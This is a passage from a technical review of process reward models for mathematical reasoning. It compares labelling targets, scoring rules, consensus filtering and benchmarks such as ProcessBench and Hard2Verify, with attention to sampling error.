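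When Lee and colleagues kept the value labels but switched to Li and Li's ranking loss, F1 rose from 27.7% to 37.9%, slightly higher than with the progress labels. The ranking loss also teaches a PRM how steps compare with one another, so both changes may help for the same reason. On the other two tests, value labels with the ranking loss scored lower than progress labels, with 45.4 on PRMBench and 44.0% on MATH500.

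The MATH500 results are weak evidence about which target is better. Progress labels scored 1.8 points higher than value labels, a difference of nine problems. Versions of CPMI that used rollout values for the first one, two or three steps scored 49.4%, 47.0% and 56.6%, so small changes to the method can shift accuracy by far more than nine problems.

CPMI resembles progress because it measures how a step changes the probability of the right answer. The full formula also accounts for plausible wrong answers, since a step can make them more probable along with the right one. In an ablation, labels based only on the right-answer half of the formula did much worse, with an F1 of 15.5% compared with 39.5% for the full formula.

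### Progress without extra rollouts

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, compared value and progress labels without giving either side more rollouts. They ran 16 rollouts from every step of solutions written by Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. From the same success rates, they made any-success labels and two sets of progress labels:

- **Combined:** the step is correct if Q^π + α · A^μ is above zero, where the best-of-4 prover's values are calculated from the policy's success rates.
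- **Ratio:** the step is correct if the success rate after it is more than a set fraction of the rate before it. The fraction was 0.8 for the smaller policy and 0.7 for the larger.

In effect, the combined label is an any-success label that also treats steep falls in the success rate as errors. With α = 0.8, the setting for the larger policy, a step that lowers the success rate from 0.5 to 0.3 still counts as correct, but a step that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 does not.

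For each set of labels, Xiong and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and a judge that writes an analysis of the step before giving its verdict. They used reinforcement learning to train the judge to match the labels.

| ProcessBench F1 | Any-success | Combined | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B classifier | 27.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |
| 1.5B judge | 36.1 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| 7B classifier | 38.9 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
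| 7B judge | 53.8 | 61.9 | 60.5 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that relative labels are consistently better, but the table supports this only for the 7B judge. In the other three rows, progress labels changed F1 by between −3.2 and +2.0 points.

One explanation is that a 7B policy can repair many mistakes. Any-success labels then mark flawed steps as correct, and training penalises a judge for flagging them. Progress labels mark some of these steps as wrong because the success rate still falls. A small judge or a plain classifier may miss such mistakes anyway, so it would benefit less from better labels.

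The judges also had different amounts of training data. Xiong and colleagues balanced each set by discarding examples with the more common label. For the smaller policy, 70.2% of any-success labels were positive, compared with 56.5% of ratio labels, so balancing would leave about 60% of the any-success examples and 87% of the ratio examples. They also tuned α and the ratio threshold, while the any-success label had nothing to tune.

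They then used the PRMs to guide the policy during generation. If the PRM rejected a step, the policy generated another, up to five times. The table shows the average accuracy on MATH500 and 1,000 held-out problems from NuminaMath. Without a PRM, the smaller policy averaged 31.2% and the larger 57.4%.

| Accuracy in search | Any-success | Combined | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B classifier | 33.4 | 33.5 | 35.2 |
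| 1.5B judge | 35.6 | 36.7 | 36.9 |
| 7B classifier | 59.6 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| 7B judge | 61.9 | 63.2 | 63.3 |

Here progress labels did better in every row, by 0.1 to 1.9 points. At both sizes, the ratio classifiers were worse than the any-success classifiers at locating errors but better at guiding search. This supports the distinction Setlur and colleagues draw between a step that is wrong and a step that doesn't help.

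Stricter classifiers also give the policy more attempts. On MATH500, the smaller ratio classifier made the policy discard an average of 476 tokens per problem, compared with 219 for the any-success classifier. But extra attempts can't explain every gain, because the 7B judge trained on ratio labels discarded less text than the one trained on any-success labels and still reached higher accuracy.

### How large a fall counts as an error

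Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, also label steps by relative progress. They count a step as correct if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. They discard every solution in which a judge disagrees with any label, then train a PRM that writes an analysis of each step and runs code to check it.

They compared several labelling rules by F1 on ProcessBench, using a 7-billion-parameter model.

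| A step is correct if | F1 |
|---|---|
| at least one rollout succeeds | 73.2 |
| the success rate falls by no more than 0.1 | 74.1 |
| the success rate falls by no more than 0.3 | 74.1 |
| the success rate falls by no more than 0.5 | 74.3 |
| the rate is at least 0.1 times the previous rate | 73.5 |
| the rate is at least 0.5 times the previous rate | 73.5 |
| the rate is at least 0.8 times the previous rate | 75.2 |
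| the rate is at least equal to the previous rate | 72.3 |

Six of the seven progress rules beat any-success, by at most 2.0 points. Zhao and colleagues compared the rules on the benchmark itself, so the 75.2% is partly the result of picking the best of several rules. The judge may also have narrowed the differences by removing solutions in which a rule had accepted a flawed step.

The strictest rule did worst. A correct step often leaves the chance of success unchanged, but sampling error can still make the measured rate fall. Zhao and colleagues used 64 rollouts per step for problems of medium difficulty. With that many rollouts, if the true rate is 0.5 before and after a step, the measured rate falls 46% of the time but drops below 0.8 times the previous measured rate only about 10% of the time. A lenient threshold therefore prevents most of these false alarms while still catching steep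 falls.

Weiyun Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, found that strict progress labels can do clear harm. They trained two PRMs with 8 billion parameters on problems that include images, using 16 rollouts per step. One learned any-success labels, and the other learned whether each step raised, lowered or did not change the success rate.

In best-of-8 selection, the any-success PRM averaged 41.1% over seven benchmarks and the progress PRM averaged 37.4%. On the paper's own benchmark of human-labelled steps, where random guessing scores 50.0, they scored 62.0 and 55.0 respectively. That benchmark tests whether a PRM can find every flawed step in a solution, while ProcessBench tests only whether it can find the earliest.

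Weiyun Wang and colleagues blame noise in the rollouts, and a simple calculation supports them. If a step leaves the true success rate at 0.5, two batches of 16 rollouts will have the same number of successes only 14% of the time. The other 86% of the time, the step would be labeled as helpful or harmful.

Their labels also ignore the size of a change. To score a solution, they averaged its step labels, counting a rise as 1, no change as 0 and a fall as −1. A solution with four tiny improvements and one mistake that left no chance of a right answer would average 0.6. The result is therefore stronger evidence against labelling steps by the direction of change than against measuring progress as a number.

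### Subtracting after training

A PRM can also learn values, with the subtraction done only when the model is used, which avoids training on noisy differences. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes this among several ways of using a reward model on ProcessBench, judging a step by the score at its end minus the score at the end of the previous step. For each model, the researchers picked the option and threshold that worked best on the GSM8K subset, so the benchmark results do not separate the effect of subtraction from that of the model.

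Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that subtracting one step's score from the next works better when training has covered the intermediate scores. They studied reward models that build up a score token by token and learn only from final answers. Earlier versions apply the training loss to the score of the complete solution. Many sets of intermediate scores can add up to the same total, so the change from one step to the next may mean little.

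Gao and colleagues trained a reward model so that its score for every prefix of a solution predicts whether the final answer will be correct. With Qwen3-0.6B, this method reached an F1 of 39.1% on ProcessBench, compared with 25.4% and 27.8% for two earlier methods. They then used differences between prefix scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Average accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 14.0% when the rewards came from the earlier method with the higher ProcessBench score. Both reward models learned only from final answers, so the improvement required no step labels or extra rollouts from partial solutions.

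## How the benchmark and the scoring rule change the ranking

Human labels clearly beat rollout labels at locating errors but not at picking answers, and some progress labels that helped in search made error location less accurate. The choice of target explains part of this pattern. Much of the rest depends on how each test works, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Right answers reached by flawed steps

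Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote ProcessBench's solutions. Zheng and colleagues sampled 200 solutions with right final answers and 200 with wrong ones for GSM8K, and 500 of each for each of the other three subsets. The models divided their work into steps very unevenly, so the team had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct redivide each solution into more comparable paragraphs.

Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error, with a reference solution to consult. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined them, until three gave the same result. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed. In the final set, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions but on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. Discarding the disputed solutions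 probably removed many of the subtlest errors from the benchmark.

Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues checked right-answer solutions by the policy from their own best-of-8 test and also found more flawed ones on harder problems.

Best-of-N counts all such solutions as successes. If only one of eight solutions to an Omni-MATH problem reaches the right answer, there is a 52% chance, at the rate above, that this solution contains an error. If it does, a PRM that detected every error would reject all eight solutions and have no basis for choosing the one with the right answer. A PRM that missed the error but detected the wrong answers would pick that solution and score higher on Best-of-N.

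Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 flawed solutions in ProcessBench that reach the correct final answer. The PRM they trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. These figures are averages across the benchmark's subsets, so the seven GSM8K solutions count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Over all 521 solutions, the rates are 3.6% and 33.4%.

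Subtracting these cases from the PRMs' results on all flawed solutions leaves their results on those with wrong final answers. The table gives the percentage of errors located.

| Training data | Final answer | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Wrong | 20.6 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | Right | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| PRM800K | Wrong | 47.6 | 37.0 | 30.6 |
| PRM800K | Right | 50.0 | 31.7 | 28.2 |

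The PRM trained on human labels located errors nearly as often when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. The PRM trained on rollout labels located them nearly twice as often or more when the answer was wrong. One would expect this difference from any-success labels.

A PRM can still do well in best-of-N if it rejects flawed solutions. Zhang and colleagues also released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they trained only on solutions where a judge and the rollouts agreed about the error. It located 53.9% of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer, and its best-of-8 average of 67.6% was the highest of any PRM its size. Rejecting flawed solutions lowers a PRM's best-of-N score only on problems where every solution with the right answer has flawed working.

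### Last step, minimum or product

Suppose a policy writes two solutions of three steps each. The solution with the right answer gets step scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and the one with the wrong answer gets 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

| Scoring rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | Solution selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.6 | Right |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.6 | Wrong |
| Product | 0.243 | 0.336 | Wrong |

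Which rule makes sense depends on what the scores estimate. If they are rollout values, the 0.3 means the completer would seldom have succeeded from step 2. The third step then raised the chance of success, and the final 0.9 already reflects this. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for rollout-trained PRMs. They object to multiplying the values because the values of successive steps depend on one another.

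PRM800K's labels mostly stop at the first error. A PRM trained on such labels learns the chance that a step is sound if all the earlier steps are. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that the whole solution is sound is then the product of the scores,

Pr(no error) = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_T.

Under this reading, the 0.3 is a serious warning that a later 0.9 can't cancel. Math-Shepherd's data instead labels every step after the first error as wrong, so the last score should already reflect any earlier mistake, which is another reason to expect the last-step rule to suit Math-Shepherd.

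Zhang and colleagues compared the scoring rules in best-of-8, using policies of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for their own two PRMs and three public ones. Two of the public PRMs come from RLHFlow, an open-source project that followed Math-Shepherd's method.

| PRM | 7B policy: last | product | minimum | 72B policy: last | product | minimum |
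|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd data | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| Public Math-Shepherd | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen, PRM800K | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |

With the smaller policy, the ranking of the two Qwen PRMs depends on the scoring rule. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data leads by 0.7 points under the last-step rule, while the one trained on PRM800K leads by 0.6 under the product and 0.7 under the minimum. When each PRM is scored with its best rule, they are 0.2 points apart.

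Zhang and colleagues conclude that the last step works best for rollout-trained PRMs, and the product or minimum for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. The PRM800K results fit this, since the last step was the worst rule with both policies. The rollout results mostly don't fit, since the last step was the best rule in only one of the eight comparisons in the first four rows, the one with Zhang and colleagues' own PRM and the smaller policy.

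Most of the exceptions come from MMLU STEM, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. With the larger policy, RLHFlow-Mistral scored 67.1% on it under the last-step rule and 83.4% under the product rule. Without MMLU STEM in the averages, the last-step rule wins five of the eight comparisons, two of them by less than 0.1 points. Perhaps PRMs trained on problems with free-form answers misjudge a final step that picks an option.

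On three Chinese benchmarks, however, scoring solutions by their last step was the worst rule for all four rollout-trained PRMs when the smaller policy wrote the solutions. The theory explains some results, but it isn't reliable enough to choose a rule without testing.

### PRMs that behave like outcome models

Zhang and colleagues also found that four open PRMs, including the public Math-Shepherd model, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score fell on a random step, it would fall on the final one in 12.5% of eight-step solutions. Under the minimum rule, these PRMs therefore often rank a solution by its final step, which usually states the answer. Zhang and colleagues infer that tuning PRMs for best-of-N has turned them into something like ORMs. In the PRMs they released, the final step had the lowest score much less often.

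The finding shows that the minimum rule often reduces to the last-step rule for these PRMs, but the inference goes a little too far, because their earlier scores could still be informative. A PRM that estimates whether the solution so far is free of errors should give its lowest score at the end, since each further step is another chance to go wrong. A perfect value model would also give a wrong answer its lowest score at the final step, where the chance of success reaches zero.

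A more informative test directly compares Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM that Alibaba had released earlier, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the larger of the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released.

| Test | 72B ORM | 72B PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, 7B policy | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Best-of-8, 72B policy | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| Best-of-64, 7B policy, six benchmarks | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| ProcessBench F1 | 38.9 | 78.3 |

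The two models are almost equally good at picking answers, but the PRM is far better at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues tested the ORM on ProcessBench by cutting each solution off after every step and scoring each partial solution. Even with this makeshift method, the ORM did better than the public Math-Shepherd PRM (31.5%) and both RLHFlow PRMs (28.4% and 26.6%).

The PRM did little better than the ORM even when it scored steps during generation. In one experiment, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter policy generated eight candidates for each next step, and the PRM kept the one it scored highest. Average accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% when the ORM chose among eight finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the PRM might work better with a search that can backtrack.

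### The policy, the number of solutions and the threshold

Whether a PRM beats majority voting can depend on which policy wrote the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat majority voting by 1.4 points on solutions from the 7-billion-parameter policy but trailed it by 0.3 points on solutions from the 72-billion-parameter policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small PRM has difficulty scoring a much larger model's solutions.

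Changing the policy can also change the PRMs' ranking. The two EurusPRM models derive their step scores from a model trained only on final answers. Under the minimum rule, they came last of eleven PRMs with the smaller policy but third and fourth with the larger one, behind only the two that Zhang and colleagues released. MMLU STEM accounts for much of this change as well. With the larger policy, they scored over 83% on it, compared with 75.3% for the PRM800K model.

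Something similar happens in programming. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematics and another on code, then used both to choose among programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the mathematics PRM led by 3.9 points when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the programs and by 0.6 points when a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family did. The two PRMs tied on programs written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model.

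The number of solutions per problem matters because a larger set gives a PRM more chances to give a wrong solution a high score, while the majority vote becomes steadier. On the three benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues tested with both 8 and 64 solutions per problem, the average lead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B over the majority vote fell from 2.2 points with 8 solutions to 0.5 with 64.

Error location uses a threshold instead of a scoring rule. Zheng and colleagues usually chose this threshold on GSM8K, but for two PRMs from Skywork, an AI company, they also tried the best threshold for each subset. On OlympiadBench, this raised the larger PRM's accuracy on sound solutions from 31.9% to 48.1% and its F1 from 22.9% to 27.1%. On MATH, F1 rose by less than a point. A bad threshold can therefore lower a PRM's F1 by several points on hard problems, but even with the best threshold, this PRM remained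 far behind the one trained on PRM800K, which reached an F1 of 50.7% on OlympiadBench.

### Differences too small to trust

Many best-of-N comparisons turn on a point or two, which is often within sampling error. If a method answers a share p of n problems correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

An accuracy of 80% on the 500 problems of MATH500 has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either way. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 points.

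Two PRMs that choose from the same solutions can be compared more precisely, because they agree on most problems. If b problems are solved only with the first PRM and c only with the second, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n. With b = 24, c = 16 and n = 500, the first PRM leads by 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.3, so chance could easily produce this lead.

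A few problems can change the ranking much more easily on a small benchmark. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME24) has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. It decides the best-of-64 comparison between Qwen's ORM and PRM. The ORM solved eleven of the problems and the PRM seven, a difference of 13.3 points. The ORM leads by 1.3 points on average over six benchmarks, but AIME24 adds 2.2 points to that lead. Without AIME24, the PRM leads by 66.3% to 65.3%.

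The large gaps in error location are much less likely to be due to chance. On the 661 flawed OlympiadBench solutions, the PRM trained on PRM800K located the error 28.3 percentage points more often than the one trained on Math-Shepherd data, while the standard error of a single PRM's rate is below 2 points.

These calculations cover only the choice of problems. Sampling new solutions or training the PRM again would add further variation.

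### Whether step accuracy predicts outcome accuracy

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *PRMBench* almost no relation between how well PRMs judge steps and how well they pick answers. Their benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 labelled steps. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o introduce particular faults, such as a redundant step, circular reasoning, a contradiction or a missing condition. One of the nine categories instead consists of several correct solutions to the same problem, which a PRM should accept. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct.

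The overall score combines F1 for sound steps with F1 for flawed steps, where F1 has its usual definition in terms of precision and recall. Random guessing scores 50. People scored 83.8, the best prompted language models 68.8, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B 68.2 and the public Math-Shepherd model 47.0.

A redundant step can be valid, so the redundancy category tests progress more than correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 50.4 on redundant steps and 73.7 on steps that contradict established facts. A low redundancy score is not a failure if the PRM is meant to find mistakes.

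PRMBench can also rank PRMs differently from ProcessBench. The larger Skywork PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B are almost level on PRMBench, at 65.1 and 65.5, but their F1 scores on ProcessBench are 42.1% and 73.5%. PRMBench uses errors inserted into solutions to MATH problems, while ProcessBench uses errors that models made, many on olympiad problems. Training on a benchmark's source data may also affect a PRM's score. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves PRMs trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench results because the benchmark was built from the same data.

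Song and colleagues then used seven PRMs to choose among eight solutions by a Qwen reasoning model. They compared the PRMs' ranking by best-of-8 accuracy with their ranking by PRMBench score. Somers' D, which is 1 if the two rankings order every pair of PRMs the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely, was −0.05. The Math-Shepherd model had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven but the second-highest best-of-8 accuracy.

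This result is weaker than it sounds because the best-of-8 averages ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so sampling error could have changed the PRMs' order. A correlation near zero is then likely even if PRMs that judge steps better also pick slightly better answers.

A comparison of more varied models found a strong relation. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. People labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts as helpful, neutral or harmful. If an agent made a mistake, later steps that depended on it also counted as harmful until the agent corrected it. The usual correctness target has no such rule for solutions that recover from an error.

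Fan and colleagues prompted 20 language models to judge the same attempts. Models that labelled more steps correctly also tended to predict better whether an attempt had succeeded, with a correlation of 0.81. Step accuracy ranged from 35.3% to 81.6%, so differences in general ability could have affected both measures. The result doesn't show that training a PRM of a given size on better step labels will improve its choice of answers. Some models with similar outcome accuracy also differed markedly in step accuracy.

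Fan and colleagues also used five of the models to select one of eight attempts at tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The table compares three rules by the percentage of tasks completed.

| Judge | First attempt judged successful | Highest share of helpful steps | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
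| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 |

Step labels helped the two weakest judges most, probably because the outcome rule takes the first attempt that a judge accepts. A lenient judge accepts many failures, so which attempt is selected depends largely on the order of the attempts. Step labels help distinguish between the accepted attempts. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, which would make one task worth 1.9 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

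### Harder tests of error location

Prompted reasoning models were already close to solving ProcessBench when it appeared in December 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini reached an F1 of 87.9%, above the 78.3% that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored a month later. Newer models therefore have little room to improve on the benchmark, and some of the remaining gap may come from errors in the human labels, which Zheng and colleagues think are most likely on olympiad problems.

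Several newer benchmarks test other aspects of step judgement. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), for example, groups its cases by pattern of reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses harder problems and solutions. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. A step counts as wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake or uses a result without sufficient justification.

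More than three quarters of the cases are open-ended, often asking for a proof, which rules out the usual rollout labels and best-of-N tests.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3% at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but only 37.3% on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, fell from 58.0% to 2.5%. GPT-5 did best on Hard2Verify, with 69.7%. The weaker models failed mainly because they accepted almost every step as correct. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a starting point for judging newer ones.

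Pandit and colleagues used the same solutions for three tasks: labelling every step, deciding whether the whole solution is sound, and finding the first error. They calculated the scores below the same way as F1 on ProcessBench.

| PRM | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |

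All three tasks use the same solutions and human labels, but the ranking for labelling every step is the reverse of the ranking for the other two. A PRM that flags steps freely can catch many of the flawed steps that follow a mistake, but a single false alarm is enough to make it reject a sound solution or name the wrong step as the first error.

The wording of the task has a similar effect on prompted models. When Pandit and colleagues asked only for the first error, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5%. When they asked for a verdict on every step and derived the first error from those verdicts, o3 scored 60.6% and Gemini scored 62.8%. Stronger models generally scored higher with the second prompt, but some weaker ones scored lower. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, for example, dropped from 45.2% to 33.6%.

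## Labels that combine rollouts with checks of correctness

Rollout labels are based on the known final answer, without a check of the reasoning, while a judge checks the reasoning but usually without the answer. Several teams have combined the two kinds of label, or used one to correct the other, to get a single PRM that locates errors and picks right answers.

### Keeping the solutions on which two labels agree

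Zhang and colleagues call their method consensus filtering. They run eight rollouts from every step of a solution and label the first step from which none succeeds as the first error. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then checks the same solution step by step. The solution stays in the training set only if both methods place the first error at the same step or both find no error. The filter would drop the four-step example at the start of this reference, because step 4 is the first step from which all eight rollouts fail, while a careful judge would name the bad subtraction in step 3.

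Agreement is informative because the two methods often fail for different reasons. Suppose the rollouts find the right step in half of all flawed six-step solutions, the judge finds it in 60%, and each method, when wrong, picks one of the six other verdicts at random. Both would be right 30% of the time and make the same mistake 3.3% of the time, so they would agree on a third of the solutions, and 90% of the agreed labels would be right.

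In practice, the mistakes of rollouts and judges are less independent than this. A small slip can be easy for a completer to repair and easy for a judge to overlook, and then neither method flags it. The filter also removes most examples of an important kind of error, flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. Rollouts seldom flag such reasoning, so the filter drops the solution if the judge finds the error and keeps it with the wrong label if the judge misses it.

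Zhang and colleagues filtered their 860,000 Qwen solutions and kept about 40%. The PRM trained on the filtered set located errors much better than the one trained on all the rollout labels and about as well as the one trained on all the judge labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly differed among the three. Filtering therefore reduced the amount of training data but not the labelling work, because the team had to run both methods on every solution. On this set, it also gave no clear advantage over using the judge alone.

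### The released models

For the PRMs they released, Zhang and colleagues applied the same filter to 3 million solutions, which left 1.5 million with any-success labels. The table compares these PRMs with the earlier one trained on PRM800K and with the judge. For best-of-8 with the judge, the team picked the solution with the highest share of steps that the judge accepted.

| Model | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8, 7B policy | Best-of-8, 72B policy |
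|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| PRM800K, 7B | 56.5 | 64.9 | 69.4 |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 69.3 | 70.7 |

Both released models did better than the human-labelled PRM on both tests, so one set of labels can serve both purposes. With the 7B policy, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat the majority vote on all seven benchmarks. With the 72B policy, it fell slightly behind the vote, entirely because of MMLU STEM, where it scored 76.4% and the vote scored 84.9%. Over the other six benchmarks, it led by 1.0 point.

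It is harder to say how much of this is due to the filter. A PRM trained on the filtered part of the 860,000 solutions had an F1 close to the judge-labelled PRM's 46.5% and about 27 points below that of the released 7B model. Both training sets went through the same kind of filter, so most of that difference must have another cause. The released models were trained on more than four times as many samples after filtering, and their solutions probably came from a wider mix of Qwen models.

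Training on the filtered solutions beat training on all 3 million rollout-labelled ones. But Zhang and colleagues don't report a PRM trained on the judge's labels for all 3 million, which would show whether the rollouts added anything at that scale.

There is indirect evidence that they did. The released 7B model beat its own judge by 12.3 points in F1, although the judge has about ten times as many parameters. It was also better at choosing answers, even after pairwise comparison raised the judge's accuracy with the 7B policy to 66.6%. By contrast, PRMs trained only on judge labels had scored about 14 points below their judges on ProcessBench. Rollouts use the reference answer, so they could remove many of the judge's mistakes from the training set.

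A control experiment by Ding and colleagues supports this. They used QwQ-32B as the judge throughout and changed only the quality of the rollout labels that its judgments had to match. Their SCAN method cleans rollout labels by accounting for the completer's ability. All three PRMs below were trained on about 100,000 samples.

| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned rollouts, no judge | 56.8 | 69.1 |
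| Raw rollouts that agree with the judge | 52.5 | 69.0 |
| Cleaned rollouts that agree with the judge | 60.8 | 70.3 |

With the same judge, better rollout labels raised F1 by 8.3 points and best-of-8 by 1.3. Checking raw rollout labels for agreement with even a strong judge helped less than cleaning them without a judge.

The results look less favourable to filtering when compared with those of Duan and colleagues, who used QwQ-32B's labels directly. Their PRM reached an F1 of 67.3% with a similar number of solutions, though the comparison is loose because they drew on far more problems. A plausible reason for the difference is that filtering discards good labels, since a strong judge is usually right when it disagrees with the rollouts. It would discard many on hard problems, where rollouts fail most often. Consensus filtering may therefore suit a mediocre judge better than an excellent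 one.

### Cleaner rollout labels with a weak judge or none

SCAN cleans rollout-based labels without using a stronger model. Ding and colleagues tested it on ProcessBench solutions, where cleaning cut the share of wrongly labelled samples from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

The PRM that Ding and colleagues trained on their full set of 197,000 samples matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in best-of-8, at 70.1%, but trailed it by 14.4 points in F1. They attribute this to the labels, arguing that rollouts give a good signal of whether a whole solution is sound, while a strong judge can locate the exact error. In a small check of 60 errors, their PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation mistakes, 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. They acknowledge that SCAN's cleaning can't find errors in solutions with right answers,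 since it treats those solutions as sound.

Xie and colleagues instead have their judge decide whether each successful rollout from a step reached the right answer only by correcting a mistake in that step. If so, they count the rollout as a failure. They then compute the any-success label from the corrected results.

The task is easier than judging a solution without help, because the judge can see the correction. Xie and colleagues could therefore use a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scores only 36.8% on ProcessBench in Ding and colleagues' tests. For the completer used in training, the step labels' agreement with human labels rose only from 66.5% to 69.3%, but the PRM's F1 rose from 30.4% to 44.3%.

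The second stage needs no judge. The trained PRM scores every step in its own training set, giving r_t for a step with label y_t. If the two differ by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label:

new y_t = r_t if |r_t − y_t| > δ, and y_t otherwise.

With δ = 0.3, a step labelled 0 that the PRM scores at 0.8 is relabelled 0.8, while a step labelled 1 that it scores at 0.75 keeps its label. Xie and colleagues retrain the PRM on the new labels and repeat the process with δ = 0.2 and then 0.1. The method works only if the PRM's scores are right more often than the labels they replace, because otherwise each round would reinforce the PRM's mistakes.

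F1 reached 57.4% after three rounds, 27 points above the starting PRM. In one of the paper's examples, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw rollouts scored this step 0.89. The score fell to 0.43 after the judge's corrections and to 0.36 after relabelling.

The judge's strength can't explain these gains, because the final PRM scored over 20 points higher than the judge. But the starting point was low. Zhang and colleagues had reached about 40% with raw rollout labels and more data, and SCAN reached 59.1% without a judge. It is also uncertain how much each of the two stages contributed. The separate accuracies that Xie and colleagues report for the intermediate PRM imply an average F1 of about 47%, not 44.3%, which would mean that more of the gain came from the judge's corrections. There is also no control trained for as many rounds on unchanged labels.

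Good error location may not require rollouts either. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, kept the solutions in the Math-Shepherd data but replaced every step label with the result of checking the final answer. All the steps of a failed solution therefore count as wrong, including the sound ones. To cope with this, the PRM divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a third option, the buffer. For a step labelled wrong, training raises

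log(p_wrong + β · p_buffer),

where β is randomly 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability p_buffer. The PRM can thus avoid part of the penalty for a doubtful label by putting probability in the buffer. The randomness stops it from putting everything there. The last step has no buffer and counts more heavily in the loss, because its label is reliable.

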